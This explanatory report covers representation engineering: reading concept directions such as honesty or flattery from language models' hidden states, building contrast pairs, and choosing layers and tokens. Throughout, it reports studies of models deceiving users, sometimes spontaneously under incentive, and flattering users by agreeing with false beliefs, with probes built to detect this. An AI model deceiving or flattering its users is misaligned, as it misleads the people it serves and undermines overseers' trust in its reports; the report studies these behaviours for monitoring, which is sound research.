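# Representation engineering: reading behaviour-related features from a model's hidden states

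## What representation engineering is and what it reads

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for finding patterns inside a neural network that go with a human-understandable concept or behaviour, such as honesty or flattery, and using those patterns to describe or change what the network is doing. Researchers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. Its readings come from the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, so they can in principle contradict that answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented it as a research area in its own right in *Representation Engineering*, but others had already trained classifiers on hidden layers and edited the contents of those layers.

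### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, so the vector at "it" can hold information about the noun "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and contains thousands of units called neurons, each computing one number from the incoming vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

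No component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, a point that the tutorial *Mechanistic Interpretability Part 4* (2025) puts as a formula:

x⁽ˡ⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Σₖ outputₖ⁽ˡ⁾(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector after layer l, and the sum runs over the components k of that layer. This is slightly simplified, because in most models the MLP takes its input after the attention heads have added their outputs. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

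A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. A 60-layer model processing a 200-token text produces 12,000 hidden states in the residual stream alone, each thousands of numbers long. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes activations by layer, model component and token position, and a reading makes little sense without all three. When Zou and colleagues tested how well a model's hidden states tracked the pleasantness of a situation, accuracy was high in the middle layers for the token "happiness" in their prompt, and in the middle and later layers for the prompt's last token.

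In theory, no single number in a hidden state should stand for anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same outputs from entirely different coordinates. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in real models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Even so, researchers usually look for a direction, which may involve all the coordinates at once.

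### Directions and the linear assumption

A direction is a vector v in the same space as the hidden states, usually scaled to length 1. To measure how far a hidden state h lies along it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the dot product:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

In a toy three-dimensional space with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (2, 1, −1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the state (−1, 2, 5) scores −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0. The 5 doesn't affect the score because the third component of v is 0. The score is the signed length of h's projection onto the line through v, or |h| cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and v. If v stands for flattery, the first state counts as more flattering than the second. We can't tell from these scores alone whether either state is flattering, because the zero of the scale has no built-in meaning. A readout score is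 informative only when compared with the scores of other texts.

All of this assumes that a flattery direction exists, an assumption researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the early evidence to word embeddings, systems such as Word2Vec that give every word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The step from man to woman is therefore roughly the same as the step from king to queen, and that shared step is a direction in the sense above.

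Hidden states are harder to interpret than word vectors because they change with the surrounding text, so the finding about word vectors does not automatically carry over. Simple linear classifiers have nonetheless recovered parts of speech, named entities and grammatical structure from transformers. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite work that attributes this to next-token prediction and the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to settle on, rather than to the architecture.

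They also separate a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all are, and find much better support for the weak one. If a direction predicts a concept well on new text, that is a reason to think the model tracks something like the concept. Failing to find such a direction is only weak evidence that the model doesn't track it, because the concept may lie along a curve or depend on several directions jointly.

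A space of 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models get round this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, of which a large space holds vastly more. These directions interfere with each other, so a state that lies far along one also gets small scores on others, and pushing a state towards one concept may affect other concepts.

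### Reading and control

Zou and colleagues define representation engineering as a top-down approach to transparency that treats representations as "the fundamental unit of analysis" and aims to understand and control how networks represent high-level concepts and processes. It has two parts, reading and control. Reading locates the representation of a concept such as truthfulness, or of a process such as lying, and uses it to monitor the model. Control alters the representation.

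Wehner and colleagues, who surveyed more than 130 papers, use the term more narrowly, to mean manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. Finding the representation is the first step of their pipeline, and a later step uses the result, typically a vector, to steer the model.

Suppose a developer records a chatbot's hidden states while it talks to customers, scores every token along a dishonesty direction, and passes the high-scoring conversations to a human. This lie detector is complete representation engineering under the 2023 definition but incomplete under the 2025 definition, because it doesn't change the model. The survey also covers the reverse case, methods that start from desired and undesired outputs and search for a vector that makes the desired ones more likely when added to the hidden states. Such a vector may control the model well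 without showing how the model represented the preference beforehand.

The choice of definition therefore determines what counts as success. A reading succeeds if its scores track the concept on new text, and an intervention succeeds if it changes the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues warn that a representation that is good for reading may not be good for control, but add that readings which do support control deserve more trust because the evidence for them is causal. From here on, this report covers reading and treats steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states, as one way to test it.

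### What neighbouring methods explain

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. The main methods of explainable AI would each explain something different about that reply.

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that mattered most to the model's output, perhaps the sentence where the user mentions having quit a job for the plan. Zou and colleagues cite studies that cast doubt on how reliable these maps are. Even an accurate map doesn't show whether the model represented that sentence as a reason for tact, flattery or alarm.

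Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, are the closest predecessor of representation reading. The method was developed on image classifiers. To find a vector for stripes, for example, a researcher collects pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's hidden states for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents stripes. The researcher then computes how much a small push along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". Representation engineering also uses such vectors, but with a language model, the two sets of examples can come from the model's own behaviour under instructions to be honest and to lie. It also inherits some of the earlier method's weaknesses. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that concept activation vectors shift from layer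 to layer and that one vector can mix several concepts, which makes it hard to interpret.

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a property can be recovered from a model's hidden states. In the business-plan case, the probe might learn from examples of sincere and insincere praise. Probing overlaps with representation reading, and Zou and colleagues list linear probes among the ways to compute a direction. They mainly add a later step, in which they seek evidence that the model uses what the probe has found, since a property can be present in a hidden state without affecting the output.

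Mechanistic interpretability explains which of a model's components compute what. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the field's founding analogy from Anthropic's transformer paper, which compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. This approach would explain the flattering reply with a circuit: particular attention heads moved the news about the job to the final position, particular neurons responded, and their outputs raised the probability of "brilliant". Researchers have traced circuits like this for narrow tasks, such as working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object.

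All of these methods can find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain responses using the standard statistics of the time. Similarly, saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of features from hidden states) and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A reading of flattery therefore needs to be compared with what the same procedure would find in noise.

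### Populations or neurons

Zou and colleagues took their main argument for studying representations rather than neurons and circuits from neuroscience. They drew on David Barack and John Krakauer, who describe two competing views of cognition. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by representational spaces, which are realised by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. On their account, the Sherringtonian view has done well with simple mechanisms but has struggled with complex phenomena, where the Hopfieldian view has shown more promise. Mechanistic interpretability takes the Sherringtonian view of neural networks, and Zou and colleagues argued that machine learning lacked a Hopfieldian counterpart.

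Zou and colleagues support the analogy with a general point about levels of explanation. One could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its machine instructions, but trying would often be useless, and the interesting regularities might not be visible at the lower level. They also give two arguments from machine learning. Tracing circuits takes a great deal of manual work. Some networks also keep functioning when experimenters delete entire layers, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

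The brain analogy is little more than a reason to try the approach, because an experimenter can record every unit of an artificial network and rerun it at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The layer-deletion results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network with backup parts would also survive deletions, and those parts can belong to circuits. Better support came from the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons, which for years seemed unreadable. In a well-known image model, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that in the language model GPT-2, automatically written explanations captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. There were exceptions. Zou and colleagues mention a model trained only to predict the next token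 of product reviews, which developed a single neuron that tracked sentiment.

Nick Cammarata, who helped produce that evidence and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, himself included, misread its classic examples. He had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. After re-examining the circuit, he reports that nothing later in the network recovers the feature. He also retrained the old image model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

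The essay offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of what looked like arbitrary mixing to functions that grew during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the figures are rough because they depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single function.

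Firmer measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about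 1% of the time or less.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear label, there are far too many labels to read.

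The two sides may be describing different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects crowded, overlapping directions in the residual stream and not among the neurons, and the residual stream is where representation engineers usually take their readings. The arithmetic connects the two. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢ for its vector. Because the hidden state is a sum, its score along any direction v is a sum as well:

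h · v = Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · v) + (terms from the attention heads and the initial token vector)

The readout score along a direction is thus largely a weighted sum of neuron activations from all earlier layers, so we can trace most of it back to individual neurons.

If Cammarata's results hold up, unreadable neurons are no longer a reason to work with directions, and the 2023 argument loses its strongest empirical support. The practical reason for using directions remains, because single neurons are hard to work with. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a behaviour as broad as honesty is unlikely to be easier to change. They also found that single neurons, selected without training by an AI agent or a simple similarity search, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better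 than keyword search. A direction represents a behaviour in one vector, and Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples to compute one.

In a typical project, researchers first define the behaviour and write contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in that behaviour. They run the model on both halves of each pair, record the hidden states and compute a direction from the differences, for instance with Zou and colleagues' Linear Artificial Tomography. If they don't know what to look for, they may train a sparse autoencoder instead. They then score new text to check that the reading generalises, and steer the model to see whether the behaviour depends on the feature. Finally, they decide what the feature represents.

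## Defining the behaviour and writing contrasting inputs

A model can recognise flattery in a letter that a user pastes into the chat, and it can also flatter the user. Zou and colleagues call the first kind of flattery a concept, something the model recognises, and the second a function, something the model does. Researchers have to decide which one they want to study before they write inputs, because each needs a different contrast.

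### Concepts and functions

To read a concept, Zou and colleagues prompt the model to estimate how much of it a text contains. Their template begins "Consider the amount of … in the following", gives the text, and ends with "The amount of … is". If the gaps are filled with "flattery" and the text is a fawning letter, the next words should describe how flattering the letter is, so the model's hidden state at the last token should hold an estimate. To create contrasting inputs, they keep the template and change the letter.

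To read a function such as honesty, researchers keep the model's reply fixed and change the instruction before it. One version of the user's message tells the model to perform the function, and the other gives it a reference instruction. In one honesty template, the message opens with "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or with "a dishonest" in place of "an honest", and the same true statement follows as the model's reply. Researchers record hidden states at every token of the reply, since the model has to keep performing the function as it writes.

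A direction found with one template can miss what the other measures. For example, a model reviewing a fawning letter may represent flattery strongly even though it isn't flattering anyone. It can also flatter a user without working out how flattering its own words are. Zou and colleagues found that a direction from the concept template, which prompts the model to consider how acceptable an action is, was useful for monitoring the model's judgement of a scenario. The function template ("Pretend you're a highly immoral person taking actions") worked better for monitoring the model's own inclination to act immorally. However, their immorality indicator also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output, possibly because the phrase is so strongly associated with immoral acts.

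The concept template can greatly affect accuracy. Zou and colleagues tested it on the utility task of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, where each item is a pair of short scenarios and one is more pleasant than the other. They reached 81.0% accuracy when they gave the scenarios to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B inside a template about happiness, and much lower accuracy without the template. Without it, the model may not assess how happy a scenario is, and Wehner and colleagues stress that the inputs have to activate a concept for its representation to appear in the hidden states. The drop may also come from reading a different token position. Zou and colleagues read the last token by default, so the template moves the reading from the end of the scenario to the point where the model is about to answer. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

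### Choosing the inputs

Researchers can take inputs from an existing dataset, write them by hand or have a model write them. Existing datasets are large and often have labels, but few isolate the behaviour of interest. Writing inputs by hand gives the most control, but it produces few inputs, and they share one author's habits of phrasing. Having a model write them takes little effort.

The source of the inputs made only a modest difference when Zou and colleagues looked for a truthfulness direction in three sizes of Llama 2. They tried fifty questions from an existing science benchmark, five examples written by a Llama model, and six standard example questions, each with a false answer added by the model. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, was 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% respectively. Results varied more with the benchmark questions, partly because each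 trial drew a new sample of them. The standard deviation over 15 trials was 3.6 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 for the other two sources.

Someone should check that the inputs contain what they are supposed to, whoever wrote them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, assigned each test prompt a social trigger such as flattery or hostility. Flattery was present in all the prompts meant to contain it, but hostility was present in only 20.0% of the prompts assigned to it. Across all seven triggers, the assigned trigger was present in 75.7% of prompts and dominant in 23.3%.

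Labels are optional. Zou and colleagues mostly pair their inputs at random, without recording which one has more of the concept. They use a few labels only to pick a layer and decide which end of the direction is positive. This keeps out annotators' biases, which would matter most where a model has information its annotators lack. But an unlabelled procedure picks up whatever varies most, which may be something superficial when there are only a handful of examples. Zou and colleagues did use labels for the concept of power, and found that pairs with a wide gap in power gave directions that generalised better.

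Matching the two halves of a pair removes some of the unwanted variation. As a rough model, let pair i have a topic that contributes tᵢ to both hidden states, let b be the contribution of the behaviour, and let c be the contribution of anything that always accompanies it, such as a longer reply:

h⁺ᵢ = tᵢ + b + c  and  h⁻ᵢ = tᵢ, so the average of h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ is b + c

Subtracting the hidden states within each pair cancels the topic the two inputs share. Adding more pairs does not remove the companion feature c, because it changes along with the behaviour. Unpaired sets of positive and negative examples work as well as pairs only if both sets contain the same mix of topics.

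How closely to match the two inputs in a pair is a separate choice. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, distinguish context-defined pairs from content-defined ones. Their deception pairs are context-defined. Both inputs contain the same reply, and only the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of the conversation) differs, describing the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In a content-defined pair, the context is the same and the reply differs. Using the same reply rules out differences in wording, length and tone, but leaves the instruction as the only difference. Content-defined pairs don't need such an instruction, but they reintroduce differences in wording, length and tone.

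Multiple-choice questions partly avoid both problems. Bajwa and Poesio describe an earlier method, contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs in which one option shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. When each half of a pair ends in a single letter, the halves don't differ in length or tone. The researcher then has to randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, or the direction may separate A from B instead. A detector built this way also needs testing on ordinary prose, because choosing a letter is very different from writing three paragraphs of praise.

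Researchers who use instructions can vary the wording to see how much it matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used a language model to write 23 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts, 16 for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or partial truth, and 7 as controls for non-deceptive behaviour. The model wrote another 34 pairs that rephrase the basic contrast, for instance as an identity ("You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful") or as a role. These 34 pairs don't specify a kind of deception, so any change in performance across them is due to the phrasing.

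Zou and colleagues typically use 5 to 128 pairs, but the right number depends on the target. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 model-written conversations and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On Gemma-3-27B-IT, cutting the set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths when the target was a high-stakes situation or a harmful reply, but by up to 0.21 when the target was whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

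The reason was the variety of cases. Within one kind of conversation, a probe reached half its total gain after about 7 to 11 examples for all three targets. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document or embellishing a text, and examples of one failure helped much less with the others. Sycophancy may have the same problem. A model can give in to the user on a fact, overpraise a poem or take the user's side in a quarrel, and fifty examples of the first may not cover the other two.

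### A stimulus set for sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. For simplicity, this example covers only one form, agreeing with a user's false belief. The table shows three first attempts at a contrast pair and a fix for each. In each pair, the sycophantic reply comes before the candid one.

| What the user believes | Draft pair | Confound | Repaired pair |
|---|---|---|---|
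| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | "What a wonderful question! Yes, you can see it from the Moon, and your pupils are lucky to have you." / "No." | Length and politeness | "Yes, you can see it from the Moon." / "No, you can't see it from the Moon." |
| Bats are blind (first half); 7 × 8 is 54 (second half) | "Yes, bats are blind." / "No, 7 × 8 is 56." | Topic | Bats in both halves: "Yes, bats are blind." / "No, bats can see." |
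| Sydney is the capital of Australia; the options are (A) Sydney and (B) Canberra | "A" / "B" | Answer letter | The same two cities, with the order of the options randomised across pairs |

With enough pairs like the first draft, a direction could score well by measuring compliments or word count. Such differences also arise unintentionally. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), deceptive replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 242 tokens and truthful ones 291. Researchers who count compliments as part of sycophancy should build separate pairs for them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a high score reflects praise or giving in on the facts.

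The repaired pairs have a subtler flaw, which is that the sycophantic reply always agrees with the user and the candid reply never does. Bajwa and Poesio deal with this by adding honest agreements. In their data, a professor states a belief, for example that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either repeats the error or names the right country. In 29% of the negative examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies these. The prompts in *From Preference Data to Personalization* include no valid claims, so they cannot show whether a model that pushes back would also do so when the user is right.

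Including honest agreements among the negative examples only partly removes agreement from a direction computed as a difference in means. Under the rough additive model above, all of the positive examples and 29% of the negatives contain agreement, so the difference keeps 71% of agreement's contribution. It also keeps all of falsehood's contribution, because every sycophantic reply in this dataset is false and every candid one is true. A trained classifier can learn to discount agreement, but it could still label every example correctly by detecting only falsehood.

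The negatives could also include replies that wrongly contradict a user who is right. These are false without being sycophantic, but they contain no agreement, so a larger share of them leaves more of the agreement signal in place. The negatives that contain both agreement and falsehood are honest mistakes, in which the model agrees with a user who is wrong because it holds the same false belief. They differ from sycophantic replies, which contradict the model's own knowledge.

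The label therefore depends on the model as well as the text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) filters its training examples by what the model believes, so that a probe for dishonesty does not become a probe for factual error. In *HACK*, a study of hallucinations (confident-sounding falsehoods), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked the model each question six times and treated it as knowing the answer only if it was right every time. This simple check would suit the sycophancy set. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about 66% of questions from one trivia dataset and 31% from another, and they gave no correct answer to almost all the remaining questions.

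Before using the Great Wall pair, one would ask the model a neutral question about the same fact six times. The pair is usable if all six answers are correct. If all six are wrong, agreeing with the user is an honest mistake rather than sycophancy. The honest mistakes will concern more obscure facts than the sycophantic examples, which introduces a confound that rewording cannot remove.

### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour

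All the replies in the table are scripted. The model processes them as if it had generated them, but it did not. The easiest way to get a model to generate flattery itself is to ask for it, with a system prompt such as "Agree with whatever the user believes". This produces many examples that need no separate labelling. In the automated pipeline for persona vectors, described in a later section, a language model writes the instructions too.

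A model that flatters on request is also following an unusual instruction, and the direction may represent that instead of flattery. Sycophancy in deployment involves no such instruction. Excluding the instruction's tokens from the reading doesn't remove this problem. Bajwa and Poesio score only the reply's tokens so that the words "honest" and "deceptive" can't affect the score directly, but attention heads still carry information from the instruction into the reply's hidden states. In a context-defined pair, all of the difference between those hidden states comes from this information.

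Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directly compared the two kinds of deception by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that contained a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance was 0.011. The two directions therefore share a component, but much of each is specific to one kind of deception.

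The classifiers transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. One trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive replies) of 0.980 on instructed deception. The best classifier trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for one trained on spontaneous examples. A classifier trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications. The evidence comes from one model, and the labels differed as well as the behaviour, since a judge labelled the spontaneous replies and the prompts determined the labels of the instructed ones. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have made the spontaneous classifiers rely less on quirks of the setting.

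Spontaneous examples are hard to collect, though they would otherwise be the obvious choice. Luikham got few spontaneous fabrications and dropped a third type, distortion, from the study because it was so difficult to produce. Simhi and colleagues used prompts with little or no pressure and found errors in roughly 4% to 14% of cases on questions that their models could answer. At a rate of 5%, collecting 100 positive examples takes 2,000 questions, and researchers must first check that the model can answer each one.

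In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the model sees an instruction to deceive while it generates a reply, and a judge then assesses the reply against the original prompt, without the instruction. Some 27–29% of the deceptive replies came without any explicit instruction. A study of sycophancy could similarly generate flattering replies with an instruction, then remove it before recording hidden states on those replies, so that the context contains no request for flattery. The replies would still have been written on request, and might be cruder than the flattery the model produces without being asked.

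### The model's own text and other people's

An easier option is to use replies written by another model or a person, but these may work less well. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that five chat models were each less uncertain about the next token when processing their own text than when processing any other model's. The effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A model's hidden states may therefore differ between text it wrote and text written by others, although a difference in uncertainty may not affect a detector.

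Early evidence favoured training detectors on natural examples. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on hallucinations that people had edited into texts. These probes generalised poorly to hallucinations that a model had produced.

Using another model's natural errors seems to be much less harmful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had several models write long factual answers, then used a stronger model with web search to mark invented names, dates and citations. They trained two probes for Mistral-Small-24B, one on its own answers and one on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02 on any test set. Both probes used small trainable additions to the model, so a direction in an unmodified model might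 transfer less well.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. It detects hallucinations in the output of six models by reading the hidden states of an observer model. After a correction for training-set size, a probe trained without one generator's text scored about 0.001 AUROC higher than a probe trained with it, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.013.

Simhi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe trained on model-specific data detected the model's own hallucinations better than one trained on data that was not model-specific, though they give no figures for the gap. They were looking for errors that a model makes on questions it can answer correctly, and these errors differ between models. On questions that both models in a pair could answer, their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

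These results are compatible if the detectors detect different things. An invented citation is wrong whoever wrote it, so a probe can learn to detect one from anyone's text. Whether a model went against its own knowledge depends on what that model knows, so detecting this may require text the model wrote itself. Slight evidence suggests that a model's own text also helps with more general readings of its hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains language models to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised a benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274.

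Sycophancy, as defined above, is the same kind of error that Simhi and colleagues studied. A developer could still reuse another model's sycophantic replies, but would have to recheck every label, because a reply that was sycophantic from one model may be an honest mistake from another.

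## Recording hidden states and computing a direction

To compute a direction, a researcher needs one vector per example, or at most one per token, all from the same place in the model. A researcher who picks a poor layer, component or token position can miss a feature that would be easy to read elsewhere.

### Choosing the layer and the component

As a rule of thumb, early layers mostly hold information about the words themselves and the last layers hold information about the next token, so abstract concepts should be easiest to read somewhere in between. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues could read factuality reliably from about a third of the way up Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and the reading stayed fairly consistent in the layers above. Where a concept is readable also depends on training.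 Zou and colleagues found that truthfulness was readable through almost all the middle and late layers of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, while accuracy often fell in the late layers of the base version, which had no chat training.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared layers by how well a direction from each one steered Llama-7B-Chat. Performance rose until about layer 13 of 32 and then declined. The best layer for steering may not be the best for reading a concept, because a change made near the top of the model has few layers left to take effect, even if the concept is still easy to read there.

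According to Wehner and colleagues, researchers commonly compute a direction at every layer. They then need labelled validation examples to choose among the layers, and this choice can inflate the reported accuracy. If none of 60 layers represents the concept, their errors are independent, and the researcher tests each on 25 pairs, there is a 73% chance that at least one layer ranks 18 or more pairs correctly. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which lowers the risk, but the reported accuracy should still come from examples that weren't used to choose the layer. Researchers can also choose the wrong layer. Using the same six examples for fitting and validation, Zou and colleagues got 54.2% on TruthfulQA from a 13-billion-parameter model, while the best layer scored 64.2%.

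Within a layer, one can read the residual stream, the output of a single attention head, or the output of the MLP. Wehner and colleagues liken the stream to a program's intermediate memory, whereas the heads and the MLP show what that layer computes. Im and Li tried steering at four places: the attention output, the stream after the model adds that output, the MLP output, and the stream after the model adds that. The last tended to work best. It's also the default for reading, since it contains whatever earlier layers have written and not yet cancelled. Some methods use individual heads, which may give a more specific signal, and keep only those where a probe is accurate. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so there are many more heads than layers to choose from.

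### Choosing the token

In a chatbot's transformer, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A reading at the first word of a reply may therefore reflect what the model is likely to write, but it can't reflect how the rest of the reply turns out.

For concepts, Zou and colleagues read the hidden state at either the last token of the template, which is their default, or the word that names the concept. On the utility task, the concept word "happiness" worked in the middle layers, and the last token worked in the middle and later layers.

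Accuracy fell more at the last token than at "happiness" when the prompt contained a misleading hint, in which the user guessed at random how happy the scenario was. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell from 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token and from 78.6% to 76.9% at "happiness". The 7- and 70-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Plausibly, the last token already carries the answer the model is about to give, including any deference to the user, while the concept token carries more of the assessment behind it. If so, comparing the two positions would help researchers study sycophancy.

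However, reading the hidden state at the concept's tokens doesn't always give higher accuracy than reading it at the last token. On science questions the concept was "truthfulness", which the tokeniser splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". With the hint present, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 59.7%, 60.6% and 51.3% at these three tokens, compared with 59.8% at the last token.

For functions, Zou and colleagues read the hidden state at every token of the reply. Lampinen and colleagues instead append "Yes" or "No" to a question and read the hidden state at that word. This lets them score both answers to every question, including the one the model would not give.

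Other researchers average the hidden states over all tokens, which gives one vector per text and reduces the effect of incidental word choices. Averaging can also hide a brief signal. If 20 tokens of flattery in a 200-token reply score 2 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2. Taking the highest token score would detect the flattery, but it would also pick up any unrelated word that happens to score high.

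### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues named their baseline procedure Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT, after the scans used in neuroimaging. It has three steps: design the stimuli and the task, collect hidden states, and fit a linear model. The templates of the previous section cover the first step. For a concept c, the second step produces the set

A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(sᵢ))[−1] : sᵢ in S }

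Here S is the set of stimuli, T_c(sᵢ) is the template filled in with stimulus sᵢ, Rep(M, x) stands for the hidden states of model M on text x at the chosen layer, and [−1] picks out the last token. For a function f there are two sets, one for the instruction to perform the function (+) and one for the reference instruction (−):

A_f^± = { Rep(M, T_f^±(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] : (qᵢ, aᵢ) in S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }

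Here qᵢ is the user's request and aᵢᵏ is the first k tokens of the reply. Letting k run from 1 to the length of the reply, |aᵢ|, gives one hidden state for each reply token.

For the third step, Zou and colleagues pair up the hidden states, subtract one from the other, scale each difference to a standard size and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the average vector d̄ from every vector dᵢ and looks for the unit vector v that maximises

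Σᵢ ((dᵢ − d̄) · v)²

The winning v is the first principal component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector. The readout score of a new text x is

Rep(M, x)ᵀv

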